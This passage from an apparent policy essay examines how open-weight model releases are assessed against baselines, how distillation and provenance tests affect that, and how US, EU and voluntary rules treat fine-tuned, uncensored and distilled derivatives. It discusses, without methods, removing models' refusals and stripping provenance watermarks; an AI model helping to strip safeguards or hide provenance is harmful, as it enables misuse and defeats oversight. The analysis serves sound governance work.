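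OpenAI's own o3, one of the models in the baseline, was certainly related to gpt-oss. OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals to estimate the most that an attacker could get from a closed model, for example by splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. It also had o3 insert mistakes into biology protocols, then trained the altered gpt-oss to find them, so o3 helped to train a model that OpenAI then compared with o3. Apart from this shared ancestry, the comparison has a more important weakness. Outsiders could not use o3 without its refusals, so the version without them probably overstates what they could already get.

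The baseline for OpenAI's next open model could include even more models related to it. *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, a commentary written soon after the release, identified no clear use for the gpt-oss models "other than distillation into Chinese models". The larger model's three million downloads a month suggest that people found other uses for it, but some may well be using it for distillation.

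### Two margins from the same scores

An invented example shows how much the choice of baseline can change the result. Alder's developer wants to publish a successor, Alder 2, which completes 57 of 100 hacking tasks. Alder completes 55, a model that another firm distilled from Alder completes 54, and the best unrelated open model completes 45.

| Baseline | Best score in it | Margin of Alder 2 |
|---|---|---|
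| Everything people can download | 55 | 2 |
| Everything except Alder | 54 | 3 |
| Unrelated models only | 45 | 12 |

The margin of 2 is the right one for deciding whether to publish Alder 2. Keeping it private would not remove Alder or the student from anyone's computer, so attackers would lose only those two points.

The margin of 12 is an estimate of how much the developer's open releases have added in total, compared with what would have happened if it had published nothing. A regulator or the developer's own board could use it to judge whether the developer's release policy is too lax. It would be the wrong basis for blocking Alder 2, because ten of the twelve points are already public.

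A developer can't solve the problem just by leaving its own models out of the baseline. In the middle row, the student model is still in the baseline, and the margin rises only from 2 to 3.

Twelve is probably too high even as an estimate of the developer's total contribution. Without Alder, the firm that made the student would have used another teacher, and the student's lineage doesn't show how well the resulting model would have done. If that model had completed 48 tasks, the developer's releases would have added 57 − 48, or 9 points.

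The two margins are consistent. If the best unrelated model already completed 45 tasks when Alder came out, Alder added 10 points and Alder 2 adds 2, for a total of 12. An assessor who counted all 10 when Alder was released has only 2 left to count.

When a developer's earlier releases raise the baseline for its next one, small increases can each pass the test and still add up to a large one. Under a rule that blocks any release that adds 5 points or more to what people can already download, a developer could start at 45, publish six models that each add 2 points, and reach 57 without breaking the rule. If the baseline were unrelated models that had stayed at 45, the rule would have blocked the third release, which would have been 6 points ahead.

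A student affects the baseline most when its teacher is closed. In the example, Alder is public and scores higher than its student, so the student changes nothing in the first row. But if the developer had kept Alder on its own servers and someone had distilled it through the API, the student would be the best open model. Publishing Alder 2 would then raise the best score among downloadable models by 3 points, compared with 12 if the developer had prevented the distillation.

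OpenAI would be in a similar position if its accusations are right. The lower figure is still correct for the release, since people can already use the student model. An awkward consequence is that a company that protects its closed models badly will find it easier to justify publishing open ones.

### Students that do better on tests than in practice

All of this assumes that a model's test score reflects what people can do with it, which may not be true of a distilled student. Distillation trains the student to reproduce the teacher's answers to a particular set of prompts. The student may score nearly as well as its teacher if those prompts resemble the test questions, and its score will partly reflect memorized answers if the prompts include them.

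To break into a hospital's network, an attacker's model has to try something, read an unexpected error message, drop the approach and try another, perhaps hundreds of times. People who collect training data usually discard failed answers, so a distilled model's training data may include few examples of its teacher recovering from a mistake.

In the earlier case, Alder stayed closed and its student set the baseline at 54. If the student is no more useful in a real attack than an ordinary open model that completes 47 tasks, Alder 2 adds about 10 points of practical ability, not 3. This assumes that Alder 2's own score is sound, which the developer should also check. If Alder were public, the student's inflated score would not affect the baseline, because Alder would set it.

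No one has directly measured how often this happens, but two of the comparisons above show how much the kind of test matters. Inkling and Kimi K2.5 are less than a point apart on the science and expert questions but 12.5 points apart on command-line tasks. An assessor who used only the questions would have judged the two models about equal.

The other comparison comes from OpenAI's study, which included a newly written test of laboratory troubleshooting that no other developer could have trained for. It was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which gpt-oss, even before OpenAI altered it, clearly beat all three open models. This could mean that the older tests overstated the other models' abilities, or equally that gpt-oss is unusually good at troubleshooting.

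A baseline can also be too low, as when OpenAI compared its altered gpt-oss with unaltered rivals. There's no reason to expect this error to cancel out a competitor's inflated test score, because the error comes from how the developer runs the comparison, while the inflation comes from how the competitor trained its model.

### What provenance tests can detect

Assessors can use provenance tests, which look for evidence of a model's ancestry in the model itself, to separate related from unrelated models. These tests can help much more with some kinds of derivative than with others.

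Methods for tracing a model's origin work best when they compare weights. Fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly and quantization only rounds them, so a derivative's weights remain closely correlated with the original's. Two models trained separately from random starting points don't show this correlation. An investigator can therefore usually tell that Alder-Uncensored came from Alder, even if its page doesn't name a parent model. A merge is harder to trace, but its weights are still close to those of the family it came from. Comparing weights doesn't help trace a distilled model to its teacher when it was built on another company's base model, and those models cause the problem here.

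For distilled students, an investigator has to look at behaviour, for example by checking whether two models make the same mistakes. Suppose each gets 40 of 100 four-option questions wrong. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.4 × 0.4 × 100 = 16 questions. With three wrong options per question, they would pick the same one on about 5 of these. If they picked the same wrong option on 14, they would probably have something in common.

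But shared wrong answers might not come from distillation. Some questions have a tempting wrong answer that every model gives, and two models may have learned the same error from the same website. The investigator should first find out how often models known to be unrelated agree on wrong answers. Even if the two models agree clearly more often than that, this wouldn't show which learned from the other, or whether both learned from a third. It also wouldn't distinguish deliberate distillation from what DeepSeek describes, where a model picks up another's answers from ordinary web pages.

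A provider can get stronger evidence by adding a hidden statistical pattern to its model's text and later checking whether a suspected student reproduces it. This works better for closed models than for open ones. In a discussion of labels for AI-generated content, Tse and colleagues point out that people who run an open model on their own machines can leave out such markers or strip them from the weights. A firm that wanted to distil Alder in secret could do the same.

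Casper and colleagues list provenance among the open technical problems for open-weight models. For now, disclosure is often more informative than testing. Outsiders know that Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to help train Inkling because the company chose to disclose it. A rule that penalised developers for having related models in their baselines would give them a reason to stop disclosing those relationships.

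### Which baseline to report

Despite these worries, the baseline for the decision about a single release should include every model that people can use, whatever its origin. A hospital's security team has to stop an attack that uses Alder's student just as it would stop one that uses an unrelated model. Thinking Machines makes a version of this argument when it observes that defenders already have to deal with models at or above Inkling's level.

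Developers can report a release's margin over unrelated models alongside its margin over a baseline that includes related ones. This requires no new tests, only labels on the existing scores. The margin over unrelated models would reveal a series of small steps, like the one from 45 to 57, that no single release assessment would show. Where the ancestry is disputed, as with DeepSeek's models, a developer can give the result with and without the suspected relatives.

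A developer could reveal the same drift without tracing ancestry by using a baseline fixed at a date. For example, it might compare every model it publishes over five years with the best open model available at the start. However, the margin over this baseline would soon include progress made by other companies. If unrelated models had improved from 45 to 56 since the chosen date, Alder 2 would still show a margin of 12, although it would be only 1 point ahead of an unrelated competitor.

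Defences also change over the same period. Thinking Machines argues that a model held back today can become less risky as defences improve. A fixed baseline does not account for this, and is better suited to a yearly review of a company's releases than to a decision about one of them.

Another way to stop the drift is to set a limit that doesn't depend on other models. The framework by Tse and colleagues uses "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" as early warnings. If the limit were 50 hacking tasks, Alder 2 would exceed it no matter which models it was related to. But Tse and colleagues add that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models.

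Testing students on realistic tasks is the most valuable of these remedies, because it matters even to someone who fully accepts the reply. A downloadable model that passes tests but fails in an attack doesn't provide the ability its scores suggest. Only the strongest one or two models in a baseline determine the margin, so a developer could limit the work to those, giving them the same alterations and tools as its own model and running them all on long tasks in simulated networks. If the strongest comparison model loses its lead on these tasks, the developer should then test the next one.

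### A moving baseline in US export rules

The United States briefly wrote a moving baseline into law. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports, issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted advanced chips and introduced the first export controls on model weights. The weight controls applied only to closed models, and the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stressed that the rule did not inhibit the publication of open weights.

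*The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that the controls required a company to get a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations (individual calculations), but exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, confirms that this exemption applied even above the 10²⁶ threshold.

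For example, if someone published an open model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a company would not need a licence to export a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶. There would be little point in guarding the closed model's weights when anyone could download a model trained with more computing power.

The rule also exempted weights derived from an open model, unless the maker's additional training exceeded a limit. According to ArentFox Schiff, the limit was the higher of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations and 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced open model. In the example, 25% of 3 × 10²⁶ is 7.5 × 10²⁵, so a company could do that much further training on an open model and still export the result freely.

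This was the "already downloadable" argument in legal form, and it took no account of who had published the open model. A developer could have loosened the controls on its own closed models by publishing a large enough open one. Distillation would have done little to move the threshold, because the rule measured training operations rather than ability, and a student model can come close to a much larger model after relatively little training. This kept inflated test scores from moving the threshold, but it also left out students' real abilities.

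The rule never had practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the auditing office of the US Congress, reports that the department considered the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive". A year after the announcement, GAO found that the rule was still legally in effect because the department had not completed the formal steps to remove it.

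The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) finally did so in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS states in the new rule that it never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, so no company ever had to compare a closed model with the strongest open one to find out whether it needed a licence.

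## Which derivatives do laws and release policies count?

Binding rules count few of the derivatives that outsiders make. A 2024 California bill defined derivatives broadly, but the governor vetoed it, and the laws California and New York have since adopted contain no such definition. In the EU, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only after a very large amount of further training. A voluntary framework from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai counts the widest range of derivatives.

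### California's four kinds of derivative

The vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have applied to "covered models", mainly those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a copy of the bill in a public collection of AI laws, defines a "covered model derivative" as any of these:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model
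- a copy that someone has modified after training by means other than fine-tuning
- a copy that someone has fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations
- a copy that someone has combined with other software

Quantized copies fit the first or second item. So do models whose refusals someone has edited out directly, because the bill lists the removal of safeguards among post-training modifications. Merges probably fit the fourth item, since another clause contains the phrase "other software, including other models". A distilled student model fits none of the items, because it isn't a copy of its teacher.

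The item on fine-tuning also requires the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this would exclude the cheap fine-tunes that outsiders actually make. The blogger thezvi explains the threshold more sensibly in *Guide to SB 1047*, saying that a fine-tune stops being a derivative only when it reaches 3 × 10²⁵ operations. It could then become a covered model itself, with its own responsible developer.

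The bill would have required a developer to write down, before training, how it would test whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", and how those tests allowed for later modifications. Critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain attacks, or something comparably grave. The bill would have barred release if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause such harm. The duty to be able to shut models down covered only derivatives under the developer's control, so a developer could still have met it after an open release. But having to account for derivatives would have made the judgment before release much more demanding.

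### What California and New York adopted instead

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Their definitions are nearly the same. Both cover "frontier models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, when they deploy a new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessment.

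Neither law defines a derivative. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) counts toward its threshold the computing power used for any fine-tuning that "the developer applies" to an earlier model. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a frontier model at home does not become a frontier developer, because becoming one requires using the threshold amount of computing power.

Harm from derivatives made by outsiders can still fall within a developer's assessment. Both laws define deployment as making a model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Under both, catastrophic risk includes a foreseeable and material risk that deployment will materially contribute to a disaster. A company that publishes weights is deploying them for modification and can easily foresee that someone will make an uncensored version, so a careful assessment under either law would include that version.

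But neither law requires a developer to test an uncensored version, or forbids a release that the developer has assessed as dangerous. A developer could probably comply by counting only the risk from the model it releases, if its own framework promised nothing more. Both laws also prohibit materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a claim that a release adds no such risk could be misleading if the developer had tested only the version that refuses harmful requests.

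California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to these definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, taking into account the views of the open-source community and others.

### New York's clause on distilled models

New York's legislature had first passed a broader law. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered any model made by "applying knowledge distillation" to one of these, if the distilled model's computing cost more than $5 million. The act counted a process as distillation only if it produced a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities".

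This clause would have covered fewer distilled models than it seems to, because the duties applied only to a "large developer", meaning one that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling someone else's frontier model would have made a frontier model under the law without becoming a large developer. The clause would mainly have covered smaller models that big companies distilled from their own or their rivals' models.

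For other derivatives, the first version required developers to describe how they would test whether a model could be modified, combined with other software or used to create another frontier model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. It also prohibited any deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of such harm.

New York has since removed the distillation clause and the cost threshold by amendment, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm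 Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The replacement text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines frontier models by computing power alone.

### Harms and models below the thresholds

Alder would be too small for any of these laws. A common rule of thumb puts the number of training operations at six times the number of weights times the number of tokens in the training data. If Alder's developer trained it on 30 trillion tokens, then:

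training operations = 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 5.4 × 10²⁴

That is about a twentieth of the threshold in California and New York. Lawmakers set the threshold high to cover the most capable models without burdening small companies. But the models that people most often uncensor and run at home are no bigger than Alder. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in future and require another law.

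The laws also leave out most of the harm that derivatives are known to cause. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. If criminals used derivatives of one model to commit 1,000 separate frauds costing $5 million each, the losses would total $5 billion, but each fraud would be far below the threshold. The definitions also exclude deepfakes of real people and AI-generated child abuse imagery, although other laws may prohibit them.

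Both laws also set a pre-AI baseline for information. They exclude the risk from information that is publicly available in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore point to a textbook or a web page, but can't argue that an older open model already gives the same answer. SB 1047 was more lenient because its exception ruled out only covered models and their derivatives as sources, so an answer available from a small open model could have counted as already public.

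The exception applies only to information, so it doesn't settle what a model should be compared with when the model itself carries out a cyberattack. A developer might still argue that a model no better than existing ones does not "materially contribute" to the harm. The statutes don't explain how to judge that.

### The EU's one-third test

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. It presumes that a model above this threshold has capabilities matching the most advanced models, and so classifies it as having "systemic risk". The provider, the company that puts the model on the market, must assess and reduce those risks even if the model is open. Alder would also be below this threshold, at about half of it.

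Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) name distillation, quantisation and merging. They treat anything a provider does to its model after the main training run as part of that model's lifecycle, and the provider must keep assessing its risks throughout. If a provider publishes a 4-bit version of its own model, the original assessment has to cover that version.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone other than the original provider who modifies a model becomes a provider only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The law firm Freshfields explains that if the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk.

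For a model Alder's size, a third of the original computing power is enough to fine-tune on another 10 trillion tokens. A hobbyist who removed Alder's refusals by fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens would use a millionth of that. Quantizing a model or averaging two sets of weights takes hardly any training. The test therefore misses nearly every derivative that matters here, because it measures the computing power used to modify a model rather than how much more dangerous the model became.

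The Commission set a high threshold so that most people could build on existing models without new paperwork. There may be room for exceptions. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes the underlying question as whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which the Commission judges case by case. Removing every refusal from a very capable model could greatly change its systemic risk at very little cost. But the Act covers only models that someone supplies in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free, so it would apply more easily to a company such as Venice.ai than to a hobbyist.

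For the original provider, the Act's definition of systemic risk is broad enough to include harm done with derivatives, because it covers reasonably foreseeable harm that can spread "across the value chain". The Commission also won't accept safety measures as a reason to take a model out of the systemic-risk class, so a provider can't get its model removed by citing refusals that anyone could strip out. In this respect the classification resembles a worst-case count.

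A provider can avoid the classification by showing that its model isn't among the most advanced. The Commission expects the threshold for "most advanced" to rise as AI improves. Two open models with the same abilities, published two years apart, could therefore be classified differently, even if the later one were just as useful to a criminal and attracted more derivatives.

Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the Code encourages open-weight developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users, because misuse is hard to monitor afterwards. These priorities are sensible, but warnings are of little use against someone who wants to remove the safeguards.

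The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties with fines on 2 August 2026, though providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects these to intensify. The one-third test is the Commission's interpretation, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding one. The test's current wording needs checking, because the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on the same subject to 18 July 2026. The year could be a mistake for 2025, or the guidelines may have been revised.

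### Voluntary frameworks

Under the framework by Tse and colleagues, which Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026, developers should first check whether a model's safeguards survive fine-tuning, direct editing, quantization, distillation and merging, and then place the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, where the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for likely modifications, the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further measures, such as a staged release or access for vetted users. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

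The framework also covers what happens if a developer finds after publication that a model belongs in the red zone. The response then has to come from hubs, defenders and others. An open model's zone therefore depends partly on how well society could cope with misuse, as well as on what the model can do and who could get it. The same model might be unacceptable one year and acceptable the next, if hospitals have repaired their systems by then.

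Tse and colleagues give no number for "broadly acceptable", so a developer that wants to publish can choose a lenient threshold. They present the staged release of GLM-5.3 as good practice but don't report how altered versions of the model performed. Z.ai, which made GLM-5.3, also helped write the framework. The framework applies only to models near the frontier and recommends lighter measures for those well behind it, so Alder would probably get a simplified evaluation.

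China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, the committee wants model providers and open-source communities to develop shared rules, tell users about the risks and responsibilities that come with a downloaded model, and specify prohibited uses. These measures spread responsibility beyond the original developer but don't provide a method for counting derivatives.

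In 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that companies had no common standard for release, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They also criticised Meta for releasing its most advanced open models without publishing an assessment of them against its own framework, which did not commit it to doing so. Tse and colleagues cite Meta's later framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, as an admission by a developer that methods for monitoring open models after release are underdeveloped.

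| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Outsiders' copies, fine-tunes and merges | Distilled students |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Mostly counted, if the original was a covered model | Not derivatives |
| RAISE Act, first version | Replaced | Testing for harmful modification | Some, above $5 million in computing |
| SB 53 | In force | Not named | Not named |
| RAISE Act, amended | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Not named | Not named |
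| EU guidelines | Not binding | Modifier becomes a provider above one-third of the original computing | A provider's own are part of the same model's life |
| Concordia AI and Z.ai | Voluntary | Counted | Included in checks on safeguards |

### Who should answer for a stranger's model?

People who want developers to take responsibility for derivatives argue that developers can foresee them and are the only ones who can act in time. Someone will almost certainly uncensor a popular open model within weeks. Before release, the developer can test an altered version, delay publication or remove dangerous material from the training data. Tse and colleagues consider removing this material one of the most durable defences available, because nobody can reactivate a skill that a model never learned. Users can still give the model dangerous information to work with, but the defence protects derivatives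 built from the model's weights as well as the original.

The first version of the RAISE Act turned this argument into a legal test. Under the New York State Senate text, harm inflicted by another person was attributed to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm and the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities. It also had to be true that the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, security measures or safety protocols.

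The word "probable" would have excluded many cases that matter to a risk assessor. Suppose a release creates a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone will use an uncensored fine-tune to kill 10,000 people. The expected toll is 10 deaths, which is a serious reason not to publish, but the attack is not a probable consequence of the release. A test of this kind may be a fair way to assign blame afterwards, but it would be a poor guide to what a developer should assess.

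Developers of open models reply that they can't control what strangers do with their models. The same duty is much heavier for them than for a closed provider, because they can't correct a mistake after release. If the penalty for a wrong forecast is large enough, a cautious company will keep its weights private, and the public will lose outside audits, private use on local machines and versions in languages that big companies neglect. Small developers would probably stop releasing weights first, because they can't pay for months of testing.

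Nobody has been able to test that prediction on a law like SB 1047, which never took effect. Thinking Machines and Amazon published open models in the second half of 2026, after California's disclosure law came into force. That suggests disclosure duties don't stop open release, but it is little evidence about the effect of making developers liable for derivatives.

Lack of control is a good reason not to hold a developer liable for every crime committed with a derivative, but it is a weak reason not to test derivatives. Before release, OpenAI and Thinking Machines both built versions of their models that didn't refuse requests, which required no control over outsiders. A rule that deters some releases isn't necessarily bad, since its purpose is to prevent the most dangerous ones. The harder problem is setting testing requirements that don't also stop a small laboratory from releasing a harmless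 model.

A duty on people who remove safeguards would be hard to enforce against many of them, although they seem a more obvious target because they act deliberately. Most accounts that publish uncensored models have published only one, and many of their owners live in another country or would be hard to identify. The duty would work better for companies that sell access to uncensored models, because they have customers, bank accounts and lawyers.

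Existing rules largely leave open who is responsible for harm caused by derivatives. Under New York's amended law, a large developer can still argue that someone else is responsible for a harm. Tse and colleagues treat responsibility for harmful modifications as unsettled, and suggest that hosting services and companies that adapt models need their own risk procedures.

### Do licence terms survive?

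A developer can try to control derivatives through the model's licence. Common open-source licences such as MIT and Apache deal mainly with copyright and redistribution and don't restrict particular uses. Some other licences prohibit military or criminal use, but Özcan and colleagues warn that such terms are hard to enforce. They cite Meta's open models, which Chinese military users allegedly adopted although Meta's licence prohibited it.

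Derivatives uploaded to a hub do not reliably keep the original model's restrictions, according to Tse and colleagues, who cite a 2026 study by Xu and colleagues. Someone who downloads a quantized copy of a merge may never see the original developer's terms. A licence still gives the developer grounds to ask a hub to remove a derivative and gives law-abiding companies a reason to avoid it, but it will not deter someone who is already planning a crime.

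### What hubs can do

Developers can't control who gets a model's weights once they are public, but hubs can still choose which models to host. Tse and colleagues therefore see hubs as the natural place for identity checks and other limits on access. The main duties in the California and New York laws fall on frontier developers, so a hub doesn't take on those duties merely by hosting an uncensored model.

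Removing the original model achieves little if its copies stay up. The version of Dolphin that Venice.ai commissioned led to 73 repackaged copies on Hugging Face, according to *Uncensored Open-weight Models*. The survey also found 110 applications that refer to the messaging service Telegram. People who use a Telegram chatbot never visit a model hub and may not notice a takedown.

A few accounts make most of the copies, but a hub that closed them would also remove many harmless models. One of the five largest accounts, mlx-community, has about 4,000 members who convert models for Apple computers. It published 218 copies of uncensored models, which made up less than half of its output.

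A more precise rule would pass a restriction from parent to copy. If a hub restricted Alder-Uncensored, it would automatically restrict every upload that listed Alder-Uncensored as its parent. This would work well for the large repackagers, who mostly work from public originals and usually have little reason to hide where a model came from. Other uploaders could easily evade the rule by leaving out the parent's name, so the hub would also have to compare weights. Distilled students built on another company's base model would escape both checks.

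Hubs also need a way to decide which models to restrict. A model's page reveals little about how people use it, and *Uncensored Open-weight Models* found more evidence in the applications built on such models. Code-sharing sites such as GitHub can therefore notice more easily than model hubs when malware generators repeatedly use a particular model. Requiring these sites to share such findings would help hubs act against the few models that matter most without restricting every uncensored one.

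Civitai's rule on depictions of children suggests that strict enforcement can work on a single hub. But the survey of text models covered only Hugging Face and GitHub, not people's own servers or Chinese hubs such as ModelScope. If only one hub enforced a rule, the makers of uncensored models could move to another, and determined users would follow them.
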